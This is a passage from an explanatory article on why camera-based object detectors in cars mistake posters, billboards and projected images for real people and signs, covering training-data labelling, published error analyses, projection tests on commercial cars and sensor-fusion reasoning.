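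Recent work disputes that reading of the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, observe that its texture images also carry colours and pieces of outline, and that the texture covers the background as well as the object. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows further examples in which shape has leaked into the supposed texture. Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept:

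| | Texture smoothed | Cut into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled | Cut into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The finer grid breaks up small parts such as eyes and wheels, so the older network depended mainly on local shape. Better training more than doubled the score of the same architecture on the finer-grid test. The networks in the table are all classifiers, and detectors may behave differently.

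A detector can accept a photographic poster as a person whether it relies on shape, texture or both, because a good print reproduces the person's outline, the local shapes of face and hands, and the textures of skin and cloth. The texture that could reveal the poster belongs to the surface underneath, such as brick or screen pixels, and a network can recognise people without giving that texture any weight.

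Context is different, because a detector that used the surroundings well could notice the billboard. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors, including Faster R-CNN and recent transformer designs, on objects cut out of photographs and placed in other natural scenes. Missed objects rose by 90 to 227 percent, while false detections fell. Cutting and pasting may leave visible traces, so they also compared objects in unaltered photographs. Detectors scored 23 to 35 percent lower on objects in the least typical scenes than on those in moderately typical ones.

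Detectors use an object's surroundings as well as its own features. But they learn in training which surroundings go with real objects, and a street is a suitable setting for a person pictured on a billboard because real people are common there. The picture may also include a suitable background of its own, such as a pavement or a living room.

The architecture can represent information about an object's surroundings. In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) studied the networks that supply image features to search systems. When they changed only the pixels outside an object, the features from the object's own region still changed, because earlier layers had already mixed in the surroundings. The same should hold for the similar networks inside detectors, so a billboard's edge can affect the features of the person printed on it. This result and the retrained depth network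 suggest that the architecture does not prevent detectors from using cues within one image.

### Causes other than missing examples

Some cues never reach the network. A detector that processes one image at a time cannot measure parallax, so that cue's strength is zero in every region, and every term in its gradient is zero regardless of the labels. Ten thousand correctly labelled posters would not teach such a detector to use parallax, though they might teach it about picture frames and surfaces.

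Low resolution weakens other cues in the same way. If a detector shrinks each frame to a third of its width to save time, a row of bricks under a mural 20 m away is little more than one pixel high instead of nearly four. At 60 m the row would be less than half a pixel high and the brick texture would disappear, but a 1.7 m tall person in the mural would still be about nine pixels high. A detector meant to find distant people has to accept figures with almost no surface detail, which may also make it more likely to accept pictures.

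Pretraining can teach a detector to ignore cues that distinguish pictures from real objects. Many detectors start from a network trained to name objects, and naming them well often requires disregarding style. The 2018 texture study also restyled ImageNet photographs to look like paintings while keeping their original classes. Training on the restyled images made networks rely more on shape and improved their accuracy and robustness, but it also trained them to classify a painted dog as a dog. In the terms of the poster example, the restyled images are pictures labelled as objects. Mao and colleagues reward the same behaviour when they score detectors on paintings, origami, toys and sculptures.

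Pretraining of this kind doesn't necessarily erase the evidence of style. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that a network trained on restyled images still relied on small, texture-rich patches. Such a network may retain information about surfaces that later training could use, so pretraining could make rule B easier to learn even while it favours rule A.

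Routine changes to training images can also leave these cues unused. Developers often vary brightness and colour at random so that a detector will work in different light, but this makes unusual brightness a less reliable sign of a screen. Removing the variation could make the detector miss more real people at dusk.

### Whether anyone has tested the number of depictions alone

The most direct test would change only the number of labelled depictions in the training data and keep the detector, its pretraining and its other images the same. No published experiment appears to have done this. Nguyen and colleagues' retraining comes close, but their network estimates depth rather than detecting objects, and they also changed its loss function.

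In the closest experiment on detectors, Zlotnikov and colleagues altered a YOLO detector's behavior by modestly changing its training images, without changing its architecture or training method. They trained the detector on a standard dataset, then trained five new copies with about 11,000 altered images added, roughly 9 percent of the total. For one copy they replaced the backgrounds, and for the other four they moved, rotated or resized objects. On ordinary test images, the five copies missed 9 to 21 percent fewer objects than the original.

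However, the altered images still showed real objects, and the researchers did not test the detectors on posters. The added training might make posters harder to reject, because it teaches a detector to find objects whatever surrounds them, and the surroundings are among the best cues that an image is on a billboard. The retrained detectors also produced 22 to 36 percent more detections in total.

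To test this directly, researchers could train the same detector with 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 posters labelled as background, replacing other background images to keep the total constant. Repeating each level with different random seeds would separate the effect of the posters from chance. Testing on new posters would show whether the detector had merely memorised the old ones, and testing on murals and screens would show whether it had learned anything about pictures in general. Researchers should also measure how often the detector misses real people, since it could reject every poster by ignoring anyone near a wall.

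## How datasets label the depictions they contain

In the two-rule example, ten posters pushed a detector towards one rule or the other depending on their label. Real training sets also contain posters and statues, because these appear in the scenes that photographers and street cameras capture. Whether the second step of the training-data explanation holds therefore depends on how annotators handled them.

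Datasets' labeling instructions differ widely. Those for PASCAL VOC, an influential benchmark with 20 classes, were unusually explicit, and Hays's lecture slides, *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*, reproduce the 2011 version. *WiderPerson* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules for a dataset of crowded scenes found through web image searches. The table compares these two datasets with three mentioned earlier.

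| Dataset | Photographic poster of a person | Statue of a person | Reflection of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Boxed as a person | No stated rule | Boxed if in a mirror, left out if on glass |
| Open Images | Boxed as a person, with a depiction flag | Boxed as a person, with a depiction flag | No stated rule |
| EuroCity Persons | Boxed in a separate class | No stated rule | Boxed in a separate class |
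| CityPersons | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| WiderPerson | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |

### Photographs boxed as objects

VOC annotators boxed objects in pictures, posters and signs if the picture was photorealistic, and left out cartoons and symbols. They also boxed toy cars that looked just like real cars, but left out "cartoony" ones.

VOC's training images could therefore include depictions that counted as background, but these were drawings. A detector could fit all of these labels by accepting whatever looks photographed and rejecting whatever looks drawn, and it would then accept the people on a billboard. For photographic posters, the labels favour rule A, which accepts anything that looks like a person. A detector trained this way learns to accept photographs of people as real, whereas a car needs it to reject them.

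The VOC rule suits a benchmark that tests recognition in photographs. It is also fairly easy to apply, because annotators judge how something looks and don't have to work out whether it was physically there. Other projects have reused the rule, including CAM2, a computer vision project at Purdue University, whose labelling guidelines repeat the sentence about pictures word for word.

The VOC labels can't be used to count posters of people, because a boxed poster has the same label as a boxed person. COCO, the benchmark behind many current detectors, is larger, with 886,284 public boxes in 80 classes, and has the same problem because its annotations include a flag for crowds but none for depictions. Counting the depictions in either dataset would require looking at the images.

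### Flags and separate classes

Depictions are easier to count in Open Images because its annotators boxed them under their ordinary class names and then set a flag, IsDepiction. *The Open Images Dataset V4* reports that 5.45 percent of the 14.6 million training boxes have this flag. That is about 796,000 depictions, nearly as many as all the boxes in COCO.

That figure covers all 600 classes together, so the share among people or cars could be higher or lower. The images also come from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and a camera behind a windscreen would record a different mixture.

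Open Images' download page, *Subset with Bounding Boxes (600 classes)*, defines a depiction as something that is "not a real physical instance" of the object. The depiction flag covers both drawings and statues.

The annotation file stores the depiction flag in a separate column from the class, and the usual detection loss doesn't use it. Unless a developer uses the flag, training treats a flagged poster of a person the same as a real person. A detector that correctly rejected every depiction would then miss about one in 18 boxes in its training set.

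Common tools leave it to the developer to filter out depictions. The loader in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, returns the depiction flag with each box. The example code on the Open Images download page selects boxes of cats and dogs by class without filtering out depictions. Developers can easily add a filter after loading the data, but these tools provide no evidence of how many do.

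How a filter treats flagged boxes matters as much as whether a developer uses one. If the developer deletes the boxes before training, the pictures remain in the images but count as background, so the detector gets hundreds of thousands of examples of pictures it should not detect. If the developer marks those regions as ignored instead, the detector learns nothing from them. A third option is to move the boxes into new classes such as "depicted person". Detectors described as "trained on Open Images" can therefore have had quite different training on pictures, even if they used the same files.

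The Open Images maintainers later added outlines for 2.7 million training objects in 350 classes. Annotators drew them only inside boxes that held a single real object, which excluded everything with the depiction flag. A network trained on the outlines alone would treat an excluded statue as background. The maintainers note that the original boxes still cover such objects, so developers can handle them separately.

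EuroCity Persons labels depictions as a separate class, which leaves the same choice open. Braun and colleagues count detections on depictions as errors in scoring, but they are less clear about how they treated depictions in training. They took no background samples from ignored regions or from around pedestrians they had excluded as too small or too hidden, and they don't list depictions among these areas. If background samples could include depictions, they trained their detector on posters as background, and the second step of the explanation is false for this detector, even though it still put boxes on some posters.

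Braun and colleagues also used this dataset to test a separate class for cyclists and other riders, who look much like pedestrians. When they counted a rider detected as a pedestrian as an error, their basic detector had a miss rate of 11.0 percent, averaged over several thresholds. Training it with riders as a second class lowered this to 10.3 percent. When they did not count such confusions, the rate barely changed, from 9.4 to 9.3 percent, so the gain came mainly from telling the two classes apart. A class for depicted people might help in a similar way, though riders are an easier case because a bicycle is a large, visible cue.

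### Why some datasets ignore pictures

CityPersons and WiderPerson mark pictures of people as regions to ignore, which affects both training and scoring. During training, the program takes no background samples from these regions, so a poster in one has no effect on the weights.

The effect on the score depends on how pedestrian benchmarks summarise results. Most use the log-average miss rate:

$$\text{log-average miss rate} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{f} \ln m(f)\right)$$

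Here $f$ takes nine values from 0.01 to 1 false positives per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. $m(f)$ is the miss rate at the threshold where the detector's false positives per image come closest to $f$ without exceeding it.

The strictest setting allows ten false detections on 1,000 images. Suppose six of a detector's ten most confident false detections are on posters. If the benchmark ignores posters, those six no longer count, and the confidence threshold can drop until six more false detections appear elsewhere. At the lower threshold the detector will probably find more real pedestrians, which reduces its miss rate even though the detector hasn't changed.

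Most of the evidence for ignoring regions concerns training. Zhang and colleagues measured a drop in log-average miss rate from 12.70 to 11.37 percent on the Caltech pedestrian benchmark. On EuroCity Persons, Braun and colleagues measured a miss rate of 10.9 percent without ignore handling and 9.4 percent with it. For small pedestrians, the rates were 24.5 and 22.8 percent.

Neither experiment measured the effect of ignoring posters. The ignored regions in Caltech are crowds and doubtful areas. Those in EuroCity Persons also include people less than 20 pixels tall, but depictions have a separate class. Many of the ignored regions contain real people, so treating them as background during training teaches the detector to miss people.

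WiderPerson comes closer, because it gives crowds their own category and its annotators used ignored regions for "fake" humans. The dataset has 13,433 ignored regions in 13,382 images, about one per image. But the paper also describes ignored regions as places that might contain real people without a precise box, so the total can't be read as a count of fakes. The gain from ignoring these regions in training is also uncertain. On the easiest test images, the paper's text reports a reduction of 3.67 percentage points, while its results table gives 1.47. The change also excluded very small pedestrians from training, so the gain can't be attributed specifically to ignoring posters and statues.

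Braun and colleagues also damaged their training labels on purpose, which shows more directly why doubtful regions are a problem:

| Change to the training labels | Log-average miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| Deleted 25% of the person boxes | 11.7% |
| Added false person boxes in random places, for 20% of the people | 9.4% |
| Added false person boxes in random places, for 50% of the people | 9.9% |
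| Added 11,000 false person boxes on things that looked like people | 12.7% |

Training on a quarter less data gave a miss rate of 10.0 percent, so most of the damage in the second row came from using real people as background. For the last row, the researchers ran a partly trained detector on the training images and labelled its most confident false detections as people. These boxes, one for every ten real pedestrians, did far more harm than five times as many boxes in random places. Some may well have contained posters, so this row is the nearest available measurement of how much a VOC-style rule would harm a car's detector, though it mixes posters with every other kind of lookalike.

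These results are a good reason to ignore a region when nobody can tell what is in it. But an annotator can tell that a billboard in plain view is a billboard. Treating it as background would give the detector a correct label for driving, and ignoring it discards that label. There is still an argument for ignoring it, because a detector that can't pick up the cues to flatness may miss more real people if it learns to reject posters. The strength of that argument depends on the detector and the image resolution, and none of these experiments tested it.

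Developers who want to use the ignored regions as counterexamples would first have to sort them. CityPersons has 13,172 ignored regions, and the published total doesn't separate posters from mannequins or reflections. A car maker might want to treat a reflection differently from a poster, since a reflection shows a real person nearby.

### Driving datasets without a class for pictures

Many driving datasets have no separate label for depictions. In its public dataset, the robotaxi company Waymo draws two-dimensional boxes around vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and it gives the detailed labelling rules in a separate specification. nuImages, a set of 93,476 driving images, has 25 classes, including "adult" and "car", according to the dataset catalogue Dataset Ninja. The class names alone don't show how to label a picture of an adult on the side of a bus. An annotator can box it as an adult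 or leave it unlabelled, and the detector learns from that choice whether to count such pictures as adults.

A picture of an object counts as background if annotators don't box it. The second step of the explanation concerns depictions labelled as depictions, but a detector with the single class "person" doesn't need such a label. It needs examples of pictures that don't count as people, and every unboxed billboard showing a person is one. A set of street images in which annotators boxed only real people would therefore already contain counterexamples, even if nobody had planned to collect any. For a detector trained on that set, the explanation has to be that the billboards were too few or too alike for it to learn rule B.

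EuroCity Persons allowed its annotators to box non-existent objects, up to 1 percent of the annotated total. With about 218,500 pedestrians, that permits nearly 2,200 false boxes. Annotators are more likely to make this mistake on a lifelike poster than on a blank wall. In a dataset without a class for depictions, a similar number of errors could cancel out much of the training signal from posters correctly left unboxed.

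Surveys of driving data contain little about how depictions are labelled. In *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) examined 78 datasets and found that annotation was often inconsistent or insufficient. They sort the things that deserve a driver's attention into 11 categories, including obstacles, accidents and unusual movements. None is for things that only look as though they deserve attention, such as pictures of pedestrians.

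### Captions as labels

Some newer detectors, including GLIP, which found so many people in empty forest images, accept any text query instead of a fixed list of classes. They learn partly from images paired with text, often from the web. A program picks out phrases in a caption, such as "a man" or "a red car", and matches them to regions of the image. The labels therefore come from the caption's writer, who usually doesn't know the caption will be used this way and has no rule about how to label depictions.

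People often name a picture by what it shows. A visitor who photographs a mural of a tiger may well caption the photo "tiger in the old town". Training on that caption makes the painted tiger an example of a tiger. The VOC rule does the same for photographic posters, but captions also include drawings and paintings. For a car's detector, these are more examples with the wrong label.

Other captions do distinguish depictions from real objects. Open Images includes 675,000 "localized narratives", in which annotators described an image aloud while moving a mouse over the things they mentioned. If an annotator says "a poster of a man" while pointing at the poster, a training program that extracts single nouns will label the region as both "poster" and "man". A program that keeps the whole phrase will label it "poster of a man", and may not label it "man" separately.

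That gap matters because a detector learns to reject "man" for the poster only if training treats "man" as a wrong answer there. Captions rarely supply wrong answers. Caption writers who mention a poster have no reason to add that no man is present, and they may leave out anything they find uninteresting. A program that treated every unmentioned phrase as wrong would get some counterexamples from posters, but it would also mark many real people as background because the captions didn't mention them. Braun and colleagues' deleted boxes show the harm this can do.

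If a detector accepts text instead of using a fixed list of classes, a developer can query it for both "person" and "picture of a person", then discard any box that matches the second query better. This needs no new training, but it works only if the detector has learned to distinguish the two phrases. If most of its training captions called pictured people just "man" or "woman", both queries may score highly on a person on a billboard and on a real pedestrian beside it.

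## How often detectors, and cars that use them, accept depictions

Labels show what a detector could have learned about pictures, but researchers have to test it on pictures to find out how many it accepts as real, and few have done so. The main evidence comes from an error analysis on European street images, a test of seven road-sign detectors, and experiments with two commercial driver-assistance systems.

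### Posters in street images

Braun and colleagues could identify false detections on pictures because EuroCity Persons labels depictions and reflections as a separate class. They sorted the false positives of their best detector, a version of Faster R-CNN, by cause at a wide range of confidence thresholds. If a false box touched an annotated person or an ignored region, they called it a localisation error, as when the detector drew a second box on a pedestrian it had already found. The remaining boxes were background mistaken for people, and the researchers counted separately those that matched a depiction or reflection.

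At a low threshold, which gave six false positives per image, about 60 percent of the false positives were localisation errors. At a much higher threshold, which gave four false positives per 1,000 images, about 40 percent were. But the share that were depictions and reflections grew as the threshold rose.

Posters and reflections can account for a growing share of false detections while causing fewer of them. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 false detections at a low threshold, 20 of them on posters, and a higher threshold removes 950, including 15 on posters. The posters' share rises from 2 to 10 percent, although their number falls from 20 to 5. The trend does show that the detector gave posters and reflections higher scores than most other things it mistook for people. Raising the threshold is therefore an inefficient way to remove them, because it also discards real pedestrians with lower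 scores.

The evidence is thin at the strict end, where four false positives per 1,000 images comes to only about 50 across the roughly 12,000 images in the daytime test set. The analysis also combines posters with reflections and doesn't give the share of posters that the detector accepted. If the test images contained 2,000 posters and the detector boxed 40 of them, it would have accepted only 2 percent, even if those 40 made up most of its confident errors. Someone could calculate that rate from the dataset's annotations.

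Low resolution accounts for some of the errors. At a rate of 0.3 false positives per image, about three-quarters of the false positives were smaller than 80 pixels. But Braun and colleagues found high-scoring false positives larger than that on depictions, reflections and clothes. With their camera, a pedestrian 80 pixels tall is about 31 m away, so some of these figures appeared as large as a real person less than 31 m away. They add that the remaining errors look hard even to a human observer. If that applies to the posters too, it weakens the last step of the training-data explanation, which assumes that people reject depictions easily.

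### Whether that detector had trained on posters

A lack of counterexamples probably isn't the whole cause of these errors, because posters in the training images probably counted as background rather than as people. Braun and colleagues don't list posters among the excluded areas, and they propose a separate class for them only as future work.

The counterexamples may still have had little effect. Faster R-CNN trains on only a small sample of the candidate boxes in each image. If 20 of an image's 20,000 background candidates overlap a poster and training draws 200 at random, it uses one of those 20 about once in every five passes over the image. The detector's second stage probably trains on posters more often, because its candidates are boxes that the first stage scored as likely objects.

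Selecting the hardest examples during training should give posters more weight. Braun and colleagues trained another detector, R-FCN, with and without this selection. Its log-average miss rate was 12.1 percent with selection and 12.2 percent without it. For partly hidden pedestrians, the rates were 44.0 and 45.6 percent. These gains are small, but selection may have reduced false positives on posters without much effect on the total. The researchers didn't report those false positives separately for R-FCN.

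For a rough comparison, *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 402 false positives by hand into 11 groups, at a threshold that gave 0.1 false positives per image. Objects mistaken for people included tree leaves and traffic lights, which look much less like a person than a poster does. Braun and colleagues estimated that detectors had cut false positives roughly tenfold in a decade while finding the same share of pedestrians. Posters may have become more prominent among the errors because detectors had stopped making cruder mistakes.

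Newer detectors' benchmark results are weak evidence of how often they accept posters as people. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, list published detectors whose miss rates on CityPersons fell from 11.0 percent in 2019 to 8.7 percent in 2022. CityPersons ignores pictures of people when scoring detectors, so the detectors could have improved this much without rejecting any more posters.

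Feifel and colleagues also trained 44 detectors and sorted their false positives into boxes of the wrong size, boxes slightly out of place, and "ghost detections" unrelated to any pedestrian. They consider ghost detections the most disruptive kind for an automated car. Their scheme has no separate category for pictures, so a box on a poster in an empty street would be a ghost detection if the benchmark counted it as a false positive. Nobody appears to have repeated the EuroCity Persons analysis with a more recent detector.

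### Seven road-sign detectors

Nassi and colleagues measured acceptance more directly while testing GhostBusters, their camera-based checker. They projected road signs onto nine surfaces and filmed them with a dashboard camera while driving past. Without the checker, the seven detectors accepted 81.2 to 99.7 percent of the projected signs.

Those rates apply to projections, which sunlight would wash out, and not to ordinary posters in daylight. The researchers also used one strong sign detector to find and crop the signs in their footage. If the projections it missed were left out of the test set, the rates are too high. Frames filmed in front of the same nine surfaces also resemble one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated frames would.

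A full comparison would also need the share of real signs that each detector finds. A detector that accepts 81 percent of projections partly distinguishes them from real signs if it finds 99 percent of the real ones. If it finds only 82 percent, it barely distinguishes the two and is just less sensitive than the other detectors.

Real signs are flat, like pictures of them, so the clue that a sign is a depiction is often outside the bounding box, for instance when a speed limit appears on a garage door. An acceptance rate of 99.7 percent therefore suggests that the detector makes little use of a sign's surface or location. It doesn't show how often a similar network would accept a poster of a person, since differences in depth could also help distinguish the poster from a real person.

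### Photographs, drawings and paintings

Acceptance depends heavily on how closely a picture resembles a photograph. Wilber, Fang and colleagues, in *BAM! The Behance Artistic Media Dataset for Recognition Beyond Photography*, illustrated this in 2017 with SSD, a detector trained on PASCAL VOC. The table gives its score for one image of each kind:

| | Bicycle | Bird | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
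| Photograph | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Comic | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Pencil drawing | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Oil painting | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Vector art | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Watercolour | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Of the 20 pictures that weren't photographs, 18 scored 0.07 or less. These are single examples chosen to make a point, so they don't show how often a detector would accept a drawing. But a detector trained on the VOC labels would learn this pattern, because the annotators labeled photorealistic pictures as objects and treated cartoons as background.

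A classifier that Wilber and colleagues trained on art scored above 0.95 on every image in the table. They took a ResNet-50 network trained on photographs and trained it further on contemporary work from Behance, a website where artists show their portfolios. People labelled part of the collection, and classifiers trained on those labels labelled the rest. The final set had 20 labels, with a median of 54,000 positive images per label.

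So a network can learn to accept drawings when they are labeled as objects in its training examples. But comparing the classifier with SSD doesn't isolate the effect of those examples, because the classifier assigns one label to a whole image, while SSD also has to locate the object.

The *COCO-O* results on paintings suggest that later detectors are better at recognizing objects in art, although average precision over many images isn't directly comparable with SSD's scores on single pictures. The training data for detectors that learn from captions probably includes many more drawings labeled as the objects they depict. Better recognition of art widens the range of pictures that a car's detector might accept, from photographic billboards to murals.

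Models that answer in words can separate a picture from its subject more explicitly. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) includes a driving scene with a stop sign on a billboard. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, described the billboard as a safety reminder that "does not directly impact vehicle operation" and rated the scene as normal. The answer was right about the sign, but the paper lists it as a failure because the test was whether the model would flag unusual scenes. The paper's object detector, OWLv2, which takes text queries, often reported things that weren't there, especially traffic signs and street lights, although those errors were on simulated images.

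### Tests on commercial cars

Mistaking a picture for a real object becomes dangerous when a car acts on the mistake. Nassi and colleagues tested this by projecting a pedestrian onto a closed road in front of a Tesla Model X with its cruise control set to 18 mph. The car treated the figure as a real person and automatically braked to 14 mph. In another test, a Tesla took a projected car for a real one. These tests show that the error can occur, but they don't measure how often it does.

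The team tested how long a projected stop sign had to be visible for the car to detect it. They projected the sign onto a white screen 2 m in front of the car for between one and 24 frames of a video running at 24 frames per second. The car detected every sign that stayed visible for more than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames, a speed that a driver would also want for real signs.

This design gives few trials for signs shown for longer. A one-frame sign can appear at 24 positions within a second, but a 24-frame sign at only one. If the team showed each position once, signs longer than ten frames appeared 105 times in total. With no failures, and assuming independent trials, the true miss rate could still be as high as 2.8 percent at 95 percent confidence. The conditions were also close to ideal, since a screen 2 m away fills far more of the image than a roadside billboard.

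Nassi and colleagues also drove a Model X with newer computer hardware towards a 42-inch television in the middle of a closed campus road. A stop sign appeared within an advertisement on the television, and the car stopped. The team has given both 125 and 500 milliseconds for how long the sign was visible. The researchers report that the car had identified the sign. The stop alone wouldn't prove that the sign caused it, because the car could have stopped for the television itself.

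The other commercial system was the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that alerts the driver. In *MobilBye* (2019), researchers drove towards a projected speed-limit sign 20 times in each hour of the day. The system accepted the sign at all hours, but most often in the evening and at night, when the projection was easier to see. It did not accept the sign when the researchers projected it in any of seven other shapes, including a star and a hexagon. The system evidently relied heavily on outline, as we would expect from the first step of the training-data explanation.

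These tests took place around 2019 and 2020. Manufacturers have changed both sensors and software since then, so the results don't show how often a current car would make the same mistakes.

### Why the other sensors did not overrule the camera

The Model X also had a forward-facing radar and ultrasonic sensors, neither of which can detect a figure projected on a road. Ultrasonic sensors on cars mainly help with parking and reach only a few metres. Radar reaches much further, but a person reflects it more weakly than a car does, and many systems discount stationary objects because roads are full of signs, drain covers and bridges. The lack of a radar detection is therefore only weak evidence that the road is clear.

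How strong the evidence has to be depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that an obstacle is real, given the readings from all the sensors. $C_{\text{false}}$ is the cost of braking for nothing, and $C_{\text{miss}}$ is the cost of failing to brake for a real obstacle. Braking has the lower expected cost when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

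which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{false}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false brake, the car should brake whenever $p$ is above 1/101, or about 1 percent.

Suppose the camera alone makes a pedestrian 90 percent likely, which is odds of 9 to 1. The radar misses one real pedestrian in five, and when nothing is there it stays silent 95 percent of the time. If the two sensors make their errors independently, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those rates:

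$$9 \times \frac{0.20}{0.95} \approx 1.9$$

The probability falls from 90 to about 65 percent, still far above 1 percent. The lack of a radar detection would prevent braking only if the radar missed fewer than about one real pedestrian in 950.

This fits the "better safe than sorry" policy that Nassi and colleagues suspect the car follows. They inferred this policy from the car's behaviour, which a different design could also produce. For example, the car might use only its camera to identify pedestrians and reserve its radar for following other vehicles.

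There is also reason to doubt that a driver-assistance system would brake on such weak evidence. Braun and colleagues note that these systems need to find only about 90 percent of pedestrians, as long as they raise almost no false alarms. A human driver can still respond to the rest. If the driver prevents 95 percent of the collisions that the system would miss, the average harm from a miss falls from 100 to 5 times the harm from a false brake, and the threshold for braking rises to 1/6, or about 17 percent. A driverless car has no such backup, so it should brake on weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to brake for a picture than a driver-assistance system with the same sensors.

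Traffic also changes the threshold. If a lorry is following closely and makes unnecessary braking ten times as harmful, the threshold rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent. A car can also respond in stages, because slowing a little does less harm than an emergency stop and allows time for a better look. The drop from 18 to 14 mph would fit this, though the test can't confirm it.

The car has limited time to gather more evidence. Feifel and colleagues estimate the distance that automatic emergency braking needs:

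$$d = 6 + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g} + v\,t$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\mu$ the friction between tyres and road, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $t$ the processing time. The 6 m consists of a 2 m margin and the 4 m from the car's rear axle to its front. With 0.4 seconds of processing and a friction of 0.3, as on a slippery road, the formula gives 22 m at 30 km/h and 45 m at 50 km/h, both rounded up. At those distances, a car's camera records little of the surface texture that could identify a picture, so the car may have to decide whether an object is real before it is close enough to record more.

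Tracking an object over several frames removes many other false detections. At 0.3 false positives per image, a camera running at 20 frames per second would produce six false pedestrians every second, so a car needs a filter like this. Braun and colleagues explain that many false pedestrians come from structures at different distances that happen to line up, and that no longer line up once the camera moves. They cite earlier research in which tracking removed up to 37 percent of false positives. A poster keeps its shape from one frame to the next, so tracking that only checks for consistency would not remove it.

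Lidar can add stronger evidence because it measures the distance to many points on a surface. A pedestrian projected onto a road does not change the road's measured shape, and a person pictured on a billboard is flat. If a lidar missed only one real pedestrian in 10,000 at the relevant distance, its failure to detect one would cut the odds in the earlier example from 9 to about 0.001, well below the level for braking. Lidar would help less with a stop sign shown on a screen, because a real stop sign is also flat.

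### Incidents and public tests

The best-known mistake outside a driving system happened in the Chinese city of Ningbo in November 2018. The city used face-recognition cameras to identify jaywalkers and display their photographs on a public screen. The system identified Dong Mingzhu, the head of the appliance maker Gree, as a jaywalker after a camera captured her face in an advertisement on the side of a bus. It had matched her face correctly but treated the picture as a person crossing the road. The traffic police acknowledged the mistake and deleted the record.

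Reported triggers of unintended behaviour in driver-assistance systems include advertisements for a lottery and a lawyer. Such reports show that pictures can cause trouble outside a planned experiment, but they don't show how often this happens, because nobody records the advertisements that cars pass without reacting.

Accepting a depiction can also make a car miss a real obstacle. In a widely watched test in March 2025, Mark Rober, an engineer who makes science videos, put up a foam wall printed with a picture of the road beyond it. A Tesla Model Y using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove through the wall, while a test car with lidar stopped. The picture showed an empty road, so a detector that looks only for people, vehicles and signs would find nothing in it, even if it could recognise depictions. The car needs a separate estimate of where the road is clear. A camera-only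 car might get one from a depth network, but those networks also misjudge pictures.

Kyle Paul, another video maker, soon repeated the test with two Teslas. An older Model Y again failed to stop by itself, but a Cybertruck with newer hardware and software stopped. The two vehicles differed in several ways, so it's unclear which difference mattered. The Cybertruck stopped without lidar, which suggests that cameras can provide enough information to detect at least one such wall.

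### False braking without a picture

Drivers call any braking without a visible cause "phantom braking." It needn't involve a phantom in Nassi and colleagues' sense, which is a projected or displayed object.

Errors in depth measurement alone can cause false braking. A pair of cameras finds distance by matching points between the left and right images, but a point in a repeated pattern has several equally good matches. With cameras 0.3 m apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a surface 30 m away shifts by 10 pixels between the images. If the surface has stripes that repeat every five pixels, the system may match the wrong stripe, measure a shift of 15 pixels and calculate that the surface is only 20 m away.

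The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes this problem in a driving test. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of it to be closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, notes that ordinary repeating patterns can have the same effect without an attacker.

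Training a detector on posters wouldn't have prevented the error in that test, because the vehicle was real and the pattern depicted nothing. Rampazzi's team changed the depth-estimation methods to handle repeated patterns, rather than just training on more examples of them. Their findings also mean that a second camera, which helps to expose flat pictures, can itself cause false alarms.

Other failures come after detection, in what the system does with a real sign it has read. *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists* (Landymore, 2026) describes Belgian tests of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system. The system displayed the wrong speed limit in 90 percent of the 30 km/h zones tested. It also correctly identified a 30 km/h sign but drove at 50 km/h moments later.

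An investigator can't tell these causes apart using only a record of the car's speed. To blame a picture for a sudden stop, they would need the detector's output from just before the car reacted and an image of what was in front of the camera.

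## How to measure which rare cases a training set lacks

Before adding missing pictures to a training set, a developer has to find out which kinds are missing. Checking for kinds that someone has already thought of mostly means counting examples, although rare kinds require very large samples. Kinds that nobody has thought of are harder to find because nobody knows to look for them.

### How many images it takes to find a rare case

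Suppose a fraction $p$ of images show a particular case, such as a person on a video screen at night. The chance that $n$ independent images include at least one example is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a case appears in a fraction $p$ of images, a random sample needs about $n = 3/p$ images to have a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. For a case that appears in 1 of 100,000 images, that is about 300,000 images. One example is rarely enough to train on. Collecting 500 takes 50 million images on average, or about 54 million for a 95 percent chance of getting at least 500.

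Finding no examples of a rare case in a sample doesn't prove that the training set has none. If annotators check 3,000 randomly chosen images and find no murals, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 image in 1,000 shows one. A training set of a million images could still contain nearly 1,000 murals.

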